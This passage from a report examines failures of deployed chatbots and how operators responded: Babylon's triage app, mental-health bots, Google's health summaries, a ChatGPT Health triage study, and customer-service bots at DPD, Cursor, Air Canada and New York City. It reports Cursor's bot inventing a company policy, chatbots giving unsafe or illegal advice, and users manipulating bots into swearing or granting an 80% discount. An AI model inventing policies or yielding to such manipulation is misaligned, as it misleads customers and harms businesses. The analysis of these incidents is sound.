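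The models raise the same conflict. The attorneys general want the sale to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and they cite cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly collected information. Jones adds that deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it, and that nobody has established whether Setzer's chats helped to train Character.AI's models. But investigators would need the old models to rerun a conversation from 2024 and see how they answered a teenager. A court could reconcile these aims by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy of the records and models, and by setting a date for its destruction. Only investigators and families seeking their own child's conversations would have access.

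## Health advice and triage: Babylon, Google and ChatGPT Health

Doctors and journalists can test a health tool from the outside, much as reporters found Character.AI's most disturbing characters by browsing its public site. They invent a patient, type in the symptoms and compare the answer with the advice a good doctor would give. This can reveal faults before anyone is hurt, and it requires no access to private conversations. Outside testers have found worrying answers this way from Babylon Health's symptom checker, two mental health chatbots, Google's search summaries and ChatGPT Health. The companies often corrected the reported answers without always fixing the fault that caused them.

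### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, offered video appointments with doctors, partly through Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its app also had a chatbot for triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The user typed a main symptom and answered questions about related ones. The chatbot then listed possible causes and recommended what to do, such as booking an appointment or going to hospital. By December 2019, people in several countries had used it more than 1.7 million times, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019).

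The chatbot relied on a knowledge graph, a set of links between diseases and symptoms that Babylon compiled from hundreds of medical sources. The company could adjust the graph for how common a disease was in each population, so a fever would suggest malaria more strongly in Rwanda than in London. Staff could trace how the software had reached an answer, which should have made faults easier to fix than in a language model.

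In *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*, Sharkey cites a Forbes report that Babylon's medical staff checked the chatbot's 100 most frequent suggestions and found that 10% to 15% were wrong or missed signs of a serious illness. Babylon delayed the launch, but some doctors remained worried. The company called the claims in the Forbes report defamatory.

David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, began testing Babylon's chatbot in 2017 and posted recordings on Twitter under a pseudonym. *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (Digital Health, 2020) reports his claim that he alerted the company that year. In May 2018, when he thought the flaws had become critical, he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators. He told Pulse that nobody acknowledged the request (*Babylon launches 'troll' attack on doctor who tested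 AI app*).

A month later Babylon announced at a public event that its software had scored 81% on questions from an exam for family doctors, who averaged 72%. Researchers who reviewed the claim in The Lancet found no convincing evidence that the chatbot could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse. The exam score also did little to answer Watkins, who was asking whether the chatbot recognised emergencies.

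### One symptom, four patients

Chest pain was the symptom that caused Babylon most trouble. The Financial Times tested it in 2018, and Watkins posted further examples later.

| Reported | Invented patient | Symptoms | What the chatbot suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Obese male smoker, 66 | Sudden chest pain, heavy sweating | A panic attack in nine out of ten such cases; no mention of a heart attack |
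| September 2019 | Female smoker, 59 | Sudden chest pain, nausea | Depression or a panic attack |
| September 2019 | Male smoker, 59 | Sudden chest pain, nausea | Possible serious heart problems; go to hospital or call an ambulance |
| February 2020 | Smoker, 67 | Central chest pain | Gastritis or a sickle cell crisis |

The first result comes from Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints*, a summary of the newspaper's report. On its website's chest pain page, the NHS told people with the same symptoms to call an ambulance.

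The 2019 pair of cases attracted the most attention because the patients differed only in sex. The Times described a very similar pair, both aged 60, in which the chatbot told the woman to contact her doctor within six hours if the symptoms lasted. Babylon replied in a blog post that the checker was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario".

That reply suggests how the difference could have arisen, although Babylon did not publish the calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that these symptoms mean a heart attack for 15% of men and 6% of women, and that the software lists only causes above 10%. The man gets a warning and the woman does not. This is a defensible way to rank likely causes, but a bad way to decide who needs an ambulance. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, anyone with a risk above about 1% (1 ÷ 101) should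 go, including both patients.

Biased medical knowledge could also have contributed. Sharkey cites British Heart Foundation research showing that women having a heart attack are 50% more likely than men to get the wrong diagnosis, and a system built on existing medical knowledge can repeat such mistakes.

### Babylon counts its critic's tests

Watkins revealed his name in late February 2020, at a Royal Society of Medicine event and on the BBC programme Newsnight. Babylon called him a troll in a public statement. It had searched its records and counted 2,400 tests by Watkins, who had raised concerns about fewer than 100 of them. A panel of senior clinicians reviewed the concerns and accepted 20 as "genuine errors", which the company says it fixed immediately. Babylon attributed almost all the others to mistakes or misrepresentations by Watkins. He disputes the total and says he ran 800 to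 900 complete tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’*.

Twenty errors amount to 0.8% of 2,400 tests, about 2.4% of 850, or more than 20% of the concerns that Watkins raised. None of these percentages measures the risk to patients, because Watkins deliberately entered warning signs of serious illness, along with common complaints such as colds, and so did not sample ordinary use. The more important figure was the share of people with a possible emergency whom the chatbot told to stay at home. Babylon was better placed than anyone to estimate it, since it could evidently search years of conversations, as it did to count Watkins's tests.

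MedCity News reported that Babylon did not say which 20 errors it had corrected, so other doctors could not repeat those tests to check the corrections. Watkins said that some fundamental flaws he had raised in 2017 remained. Babylon argued that he had refused its invitations to meet its doctors and that no patient had reported harm, but, as with Tessa, the absence of complaints was weak evidence of safety.

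Publishing a critic's test records may also discourage other people from reporting faults. In *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic*, Babylon told Lovett that the data was statistical, concerned invented patients and identified nobody's health problems. That answers the privacy complaint reasonably well, but Watkins also found the message to critics "mildly threatening" and wondered how the company's own employees could speak up after that. MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’* later described anonymous emails to Watkins from former staff who shared his concerns.

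### What the regulator said in private

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices in Britain, began analysing safety concerns about the chatbot in 2018. In February 2019 it published a notice that Babylon had changed several elements in response to complaints. That month Watkins posted another example, in which the chatbot suggested osteoporosis to a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump. He wrote to the MHRA again and got a reply in August.

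The chatbot was a Class 1 device, the lowest-risk category, which limited the scrutiny it received. On 4 December 2020 (the date given in HSJ's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*), Duncan McPherson, the MHRA's clinical director for devices, finally told Watkins: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." He added that several of them fell outside the agency's remit and that confidentiality prevented him from discussing any particular investigation.

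The public learned of the letter from the press three months later. In *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021), Babylon said that the MHRA had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalty. This was weak reassurance, because the agency could say little publicly about a named manufacturer even if it was worried. It refused to release doctors' letters about the company for the same reason in *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (MHRA, 2021).

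Babylon went bankrupt in September 2023 after a rescue merger failed. Its NHS practice was sold and its other services closed, according to *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?* (Powell, 2026). Nothing in the public record shows that Babylon withdrew the chatbot because of its medical errors. Watkins dates the first warning to 2017, but the case has no clear date of containment.

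### Woebot and Wysa miss a child's disclosure

In December 2018 the BBC reported a similar test of Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots that offered exercises for anxiety and low mood. Its reporter posed as a 12-year-old who was being sexually abused. Neither chatbot told the child to seek emergency help, according to *Safety*, a chapter on digital mental health services. Woebot praised "how much you care about connection". When the reporter reworded the message, Woebot gave a different answer that was no more useful. The chatbots also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

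England's Children's Commissioner, Anne Longfield, said the apps were unfit for children and should pass such messages to a human, HerFamily reported. An NHS trust in London had been recommending Wysa for children after trying it with staff and young people, but testers in a friendly trial can easily leave out the most important message.

Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Touchkin, the company behind Wysa, promised an update but kept promoting the app for teenagers. It argued that Wysa would not increase the risk of self-harm even when the app misread a message. That may have been true, but a harmless reply does not get a child who reports abuse the help they need from an adult.

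BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* reports that Woebot's makers dealt with the fault. In a much later test, Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, testers posing as 13-year-olds got Wysa to play adult sexual games and celebrate eating disorder behaviour. The organisation rated the app's risk to teenagers "Unacceptable". The software may have changed a great deal since 2018, so this does not prove that the original repair failed. Still, Wysa was open to 13-year-olds throughout, and Touchkin had known since the BBC's test how badly the app could misread a child.

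### Google removes two summaries

AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. They can mislead patients in similar ways to a chatbot, although the user is searching rather than holding a conversation. The first reports of a Guardian investigation into their health advice appeared on 2 January 2026. The investigation found dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026).

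Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that experts were particularly alarmed by the information about liver blood tests. The summaries gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. For example, if a laboratory's upper limit for a substance were 45 for men and 35 for women (invented figures), a summary that gave only the men's limit would wrongly reassure a woman whose result was 40. Someone with serious liver disease might then skip a follow-up appointment.

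By 11 January Google had removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Two days later, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that people who typed them saw excerpts from ordinary search results instead. Google therefore removed the summaries within nine days of the first public report, though the Guardian may have contacted it earlier.

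Google defended most of the answers. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and concluded that many were not inaccurate and were supported by high-quality websites. But authoritative sources don't guarantee a safe answer, as Tessa had shown. A number that is correct on a hospital's page, under a heading that explains whom it applies to, can mislead when a summary omits the heading.

Slightly reworded versions of the two questions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) adds that Google had acted only on the flagged phrases, not on health searches in general. A summary for a reworded question was not necessarily as bad as the original one. Google said it also worked on "broad improvements"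 but would not comment on individual removals, so outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected how the summaries handled test results.

### Why a corrected answer can leave the fault in place

People rarely ask the same medical question in the same words. If there are five ways to begin a question about liver tests, four ways to say "normal range" and five names for the test, they combine into 100 possible searches, and blocking two leaves 98. Those two may be the most popular, so blocking them could protect much more than 2% of people. But even if they account for 40% of the traffic, most people will still see a summary. The same fault could also affect questions about kidney or thyroid results, which nobody reported.

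A narrow patch is also easy to mistake for a complete repair, because an engineer or journalist who retypes the reported question will see that the bad answer has gone. A more demanding check would use questions the engineers had not seen while making the repair, including rewordings and questions about related tests or a different kind of patient. As with the filter proposed for Tessa, a perfect score on 50 such questions would not rule out rare failures.

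The chest-pain tests of Babylon's chatbot show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a chatbot has been fixed. In 2018 the chatbot gave a male smoker dangerous advice, and in 2019 it gave a similar man good advice but a woman bad advice. Babylon might have corrected the advice only for men, or the two men's results might have differed because of their symptoms. The 2018 patient was sweating, while the 2019 patients felt sick, and Babylon itself said that a different symptom could change the result. Only the company could have compared the old and new versions on the same patients.

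Blocking a single question is still a sensible first step, because it is quick and more people may ask the question once newspapers have printed it. Removing every health summary would protect more people from bad answers but would also remove many accurate ones. It is a mistake, though, to close the incident after blocking the question, before anyone has found out how far the fault extends.

### ChatGPT Health and its first independent test

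OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The feature lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health to ChatGPT, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* explains that OpenAI first opened it to a small group of users outside the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The often-repeated figure of 40 million daily users, which OpenAI published before the launch, covers everyone who asked ChatGPT about health.

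Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested the new tool between 9 and 11 January for their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each of the 30 medical scenarios in the main analysis had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added measurements such as blood results and pulse. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to decide how urgent each case was, then agreed on a final answer.

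The researchers then did systematically what Watkins had done by hand, changing one detail of a patient at a time. They varied the patient's race (Black or White) and sex, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. This gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 versions, or 960 replies in total. They sent every message in a new conversation and asked for one of four answers, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

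Half the scenarios had a single correct answer. These are the results for them:

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

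The tool did best on cases of intermediate urgency and worst at the two extremes. One peer reviewer, in the review file published with Ramaswamy's paper, thought this pattern probably reflected the model's training data. For minor complaints, the tool correctly told people to stay at home in 66% of replies when the message included measurements, and in 5% when it didn't. Too much caution is also a problem because it sends healthy people to busy surgeries, but the missed emergencies attracted most of the attention.

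### What the 52% covers

Most headlines reported that ChatGPT Health had missed more than half of medical emergencies. That figure (52%, or 33 of 64 replies) is based on just two patients. For the one with a worsening asthma attack, the tool advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 replies. For the other, who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it gave the same advice in 5 of 32.

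The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The tool sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 replies. Adding these replies to the other 64 lowers the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for real patients, because the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. Sixteen variations on one asthma attack provide much less information about emergencies in general than 16 different emergencies would.

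The asthma result is still alarming. One version of the message included a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which together with the other measurements pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The tool's explanations sometimes identified the danger but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. ChatGPT Health's main attraction is that it can read records such as blood results, but these may have made its advice worse for the patient with diabetes, since all five mistakes came from the version that included them.

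Some of the better results deserve caution too. The researchers accepted either of two adjacent answers for borderline cases, and 99.5% of replies in the most urgent group fell within that range. But one of those cases was appendicitis, for which the researchers also accepted a reply that the patient could wait a day or two.

In borderline cases, remarks that played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex. Among clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner, the advice was not urgent enough in 17% of replies to women and 14% of replies to men. The study had too few failures to rule out a sizeable difference between the sexes in either direction.

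### Crisis alerts that came and went

ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a crisis hotline when someone was at high risk of suicide. When researchers tested this with seven scenarios, the alert appeared in only 41 of 224 replies. In one high-risk scenario, it appeared every time the message described only symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added measurements to the same description. They did not establish why, but one possibility is that software that checked the whole message for distress gave less weight to a few sentences among many medical results.

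A senior member of the team described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Whether they were inverted depends on how one scenario is classified, because the paper's supplement labels it as passive suicidal thoughts but groups it with active ones. If it is counted as passive, the alert appeared in 39% of replies to the lowest-risk group and 17% of replies to the highest-risk group. If it is counted as active, the lowest-risk group has the lowest rate, at 6%. Either way, the alert was missing from 80 of the 96 replies to the highest-risk group, which is a stronger reason for concern than the possible inversion.

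Replies without an alert did not always give careless advice. In the psychiatric cases with one correct answer, only 1 of 64 replies recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. But a next-day appointment doesn't provide the immediate help that a hotline does.

### OpenAI's reply and the problem of retesting

The paper appeared on 23 February 2026, six weeks after the tests. OpenAI told Pulse that it welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically used the tool. It also said that it continuously updated the model. OpenAI did not announce a withdrawal or name a specific correction.

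OpenAI's first objection has some merit. The researchers told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask questions first. A real conversation might have brought out more symptoms and led to better advice, but it might also have led to worse advice, since real patients leave symptoms out or describe them vaguely. The objection is weakest for the asthma case that included measurements, because the message already contained enough information for doctors to recognise an emergency.

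The second objection means the results date quickly. The researchers logged the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. January's error rates should therefore not be used to describe the tool at the end of the year. But regular updates do not show that a particular fault has gone. The Mount Sinai team planned to test later versions and to extend the tests to children's health, medication safety and languages other than English.

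The team published its scenarios and message templates, so anyone, including OpenAI, can rerun them and compare versions of the tool directly. But publication also lets a developer fix the asthma case and little else. A convincing retest would repeat the original cases and add new emergencies that develop gradually and stay private until the test is over. Thirty such emergencies, with two versions of each, would reveal far more about the tool than another 16 variations on the same patient.

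### Lawsuits over medical advice

Tests on invented patients cannot show what happens after someone follows bad advice. Lawsuits can reveal such cases, although they begin with allegations not yet tested in court. In July 2026 a pastor sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice about a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He alleges that its "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" nearly killed him (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*). Years earlier, Watkins had tested Babylon's chatbot on an imaginary patient with the same condition and recorded it reassuring the patient.

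In a second case, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. His lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026).

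A test like Mount Sinai's, with one message per conversation, could not have found the problem Rosenthal alleges, that ChatGPT kept helping him through one decision after another. His lawyers may also be able to obtain the company's internal records, which no outside tester can see. But legal action is slow. At least nine months passed between his hospital stay and the news report, while the Mount Sinai researchers had results within days of the launch.

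## Customer service: DPD, Air Canada, Cursor and New York City

A chatbot that answers questions about parcels, fares or permits is unlikely to cause serious injury, but its mistakes can cost customers money or lead businesses to break the law. Operators have corrected such mistakes at very different speeds. The parcel firm DPD took at most about two days to switch off a chatbot that swore. New York City kept its business chatbot online for 22 months after journalists showed that it was misstating the law.

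| Operator | Fault | Who found it | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPD | Chatbot swore and insulted the company, January 2024 | A customer, who posted about it on 18 January | Switched off the AI part by 20 January | DPD set about updating the AI part |
| Cursor | Support bot invented a login rule, April 2025 | Customers, one of whom posted the reply on Reddit | A founder's public correction, about three hours after the post | Login bug fixed, AI replies labelled |
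| Air Canada | Chatbot gave the wrong rule on bereavement fares, November 2022 | A customer, who sent a screenshot on 5 February 2023 | Admitted the error on 8 February and noted it for an update | Tribunal ordered payment on 14 February 2024 |
| New York City | Chatbot advised businesses to break the law, from October 2023 | Journalists, who published on 29 March 2024 | Stronger disclaimer within days | Removed by 4 February 2026 |

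### DPD's swearing chatbot

In January 2024, DPD's chatbot could not help Ashley Beauchamp find a missing parcel. He asked it to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear, and it did both. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reproduces some of its replies, including a haiku that began "DPD is a useless chatbot".

Beauchamp posted the exchange on 18 January, and it spread quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and said it had switched off the AI part immediately. The exact hour of the shutdown is unknown, but Gregory (2024), in *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, reported it on the morning of 20 January.

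Switching off the AI part of the chatbot was an easy decision for DPD. The company told TechInformed that it had run the AI alongside human customer service for years, so customers still had someone to ask. The fault was also obvious without expert knowledge. But DPD's statement did not explain what the update had changed. The chatbot had lost its limits on swearing and may have lost others, and its answers about parcels could also have become worse.

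Beauchamp provoked the swearing, which embarrassed DPD but did him no harm. His original problem was still unresolved after DPD disabled the chatbot. He told ITV that he had heard nothing from the company and knew only that his parcel had gone back.

### Cursor's invented login rule

The start-up Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In April 2025 some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support, and an AI bot called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule. The bot told several customers the same thing, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025).

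A software bug was causing the logouts. Anysphere had changed how it handled sessions, the records of which devices are logged in, to make them more secure. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report in The Register that the fault appeared to be a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections it created unwanted sessions. For example, an editor that gets no answer in time might send a second login request, and the server might then open two sessions for one computer and later close the one in use.

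The bot probably had no information about this bug, because Anysphere was still investigating it when the complaints became public. It made up a rule that matched what customers were seeing. This could have delayed the repair as well as annoying customers, since people who believe a fault is intended have no reason to report it.

The user who had received the email posted about it on Reddit. Others took it as official confirmation of a new policy, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Moderators then locked the discussion and removed the original post, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025). Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, corrected the bot on the same forum: "We have no such policy." His reply came about three hours later, Fanatical Futurist reports.

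Those three hours cover only the public part of the incident. It is not known when the bot sent its first false reply, or whether Anysphere wrote to everyone who received one. A customer who never looked at Reddit could have continued to believe the rule was real.

Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the user who had complained and began labelling AI replies to support emails. The labels addressed a separate complaint, that Sam had a human name and the email didn't disclose that a machine had written it. Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, argued that Cursor could have avoided the mess if its leaders had understood that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

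A label gives customers a reason to doubt a strange answer and ask for a person, but it does not stop the model from inventing another rule. Anysphere kept AI-assisted replies as the "first filter" for support emails. A more thorough repair would have let the bot state a policy only when it could quote a written one, and would have sent unexplained technical faults to an engineer. Anysphere may have made these changes without announcing them. The company also continued to use automated support internally. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by December 2025 an AI help desk was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets.

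### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

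Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before the flight home. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

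The screenshot is the earliest documented warning, and it came 86 days after the wrong answer. The chatbot may have been giving that answer long before Moffatt asked. It is also unclear when Air Canada corrected the answer, so nobody outside the airline can calculate the response time.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) doesn't establish that AI invented the policy, although later accounts often describe the case that way. The airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the chatbot's formal wording reads like a script written by a person. If it was a script, an employee could have found the mistake by comparing it with the page it linked to.

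### The tribunal's reasoning

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points.

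Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many reports say the airline made that claim outright, but the wording is Rivers's. In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

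The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was available through the link. Rivers said Air Canada had not explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He therefore found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had had to pay the full fare.

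Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement rate for the same flights. They seem to be C$20 too low, because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10, both in the airline's favour. The two full fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23.

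### How far the decision reaches

This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers could not consider whether the terms excluded liability. A company that produced its contract might do better, but it would still have to explain why a customer should have expected the chatbot to be wrong.

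Lawyers elsewhere nevertheless use the case as a starting point. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) use it to ask whether a South African company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers now make businesses bear the cost when their chatbots invent policies.

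The reasonable reliance requirement should protect companies from some claims. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small British business whose customer spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount. The chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa notes that the customer's behaviour makes this case easier than most. Someone who spends an hour extracting a discount can hardly claim to have trusted the shop's advice, whereas Moffatt asked an ordinary question and followed the answer.

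Hinojosa analyzes the problem using apparent authority, a rule that can hold a business to a promise made by someone who reasonably appears to speak for it. Rivers did not need that rule because he compensated Moffatt for a careless statement rather than treating the chatbot's answer as a binding offer. The distinction would matter more if a chatbot promised something worth far more than the customer had spent.

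The law firm Manatt recommends in *AI Gone Wild* that companies give customer service staff a formal procedure for cases in which a chatbot's answer conflicts with official policy. Air Canada's employee had the screenshot, recognised the error and passed on a note about the chatbot, but the customer still had to go to a tribunal. A procedure that paid such small claims automatically would have cost the airline about C$650 in this case and given someone a reason to count how many other passengers had received the same answer.

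### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to the public in autumn 2023. Mayor Eric Adams announced it in October, though the city's auditors date the launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

On 29 March 2024, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published its tests of the chatbot with the local newsroom THE CITY. The chatbot had answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. Quartz quotes the chatbot's answer that landlords "are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance". The city has banned discrimination against these tenants since 2008, with some exceptions.

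City officials knew about the Air Canada case before this happened. At a public panel in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned the airline's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." He also told the audience that New York's chatbot had earned people's trust, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

### Adams's case for keeping it and the case against

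Adams acknowledged on 2 April that some answers were wrong, but kept the chatbot online. He said he had given his staff the whole article and told them to fix the problems. He argued that technology develops by people using it and finding its faults, and that only fearful people run away from it at the first difficulty. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes in its early days and then improved.

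This argument has some merit. Real users ask questions that testers don't think of, and if a city withdrew every imperfect service, it would have very few left. The chatbot was also available at any hour without a wait, which is useful to a shopkeeper who works all day.

In *New York City's AI chatbot*, Offenhartz (2024) quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington, also quoted there, pointed out that people trust government differently, so officials should consider what happens to someone who follows the chatbot's advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, another critic quoted there, thought that replacing a person with a chatbot meant losing accountability and getting nothing in return. Los Angeles's chatbots, by contrast, used carefully selected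 content and no language model.

The critics have the better argument, mainly because the chatbot's users are poorly placed to notice its mistakes. A driver whom MapQuest sent to the wrong street found out on arrival. But a restaurant owner who asks whether she may keep part of her staff's tips does not know the law and has no reason to doubt a confident answer on a government website. She might learn of the mistake only when a worker complains or an inspector visits. Until then, her staff would lose tips because of a chatbot they never agreed to help test.

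Removing the chatbot would also have taken little from the public, since its source material was already on the city's website. The city could have kept the chatbot for simple tasks, such as finding the right form, and referred anyone asking about legal duties to the relevant page until its answers passed a proper test.

### What the retests found

On the day Adams defended the chatbot, The Markup asked it twice, in identical words, whether tenants may withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs. A tenants' lawyer had already asked and received a flat no. The two new answers differed drastically from the one he got, which suggested that the city was changing the chatbot. A day later, in Offenhartz's test, the chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, provided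 it told the customers.

Over the following months the city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 the city widened the range again by adding content from 311, its general information service.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows that the chatbot's answers were inconsistent that summer. When auditors asked about disposing of business rubbish, it replied that it had no information and could discuss only city government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It failed on "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but succeeded once the auditors used a more usual word order. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warned that this might disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited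 English.

The technology office disputed the findings and cited its own statistics, so the two sides drew very different pictures from the same records:

| Measure | Technology office | Auditors | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | The office counted only prompts recorded in one category; the auditors counted all questions asked |
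| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The office divided by all questions; the auditors divided by the number of people who gave a rating |

Both feedback figures appear to come from the same 50 complaints. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 50 of them to complain. Dividing 50 by all the questions means assuming that everyone who didn't click was satisfied. Dividing by 70 probably makes the chatbot look worse than it was, because unhappy people are more likely to leave a rating. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was wrong, since users can be happy with a wrong answer.

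The accuracy figures are more informative, but they come from the office's own judgement of the answers. They also leave out answers the office marked "Room for Improvement". The office recorded no inconsistent answers in its August report, but the auditors found some by asking the same question twice. Someone who reads each answer once can miss inconsistencies, because each answer may look reasonable by itself.

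The examples from the auditors' own tests are mostly refusals and inconsistencies. They do not show that the chatbot was still recommending illegal conduct in 2025, so the most dangerous advice may have stopped before the chatbot was removed. But the city never announced when it had corrected that advice. The auditors recommended structured tests for further faults. The technology office replied that it already ran such tests, and supplied a one-page summary of one from 2023.

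### Half a million dollars

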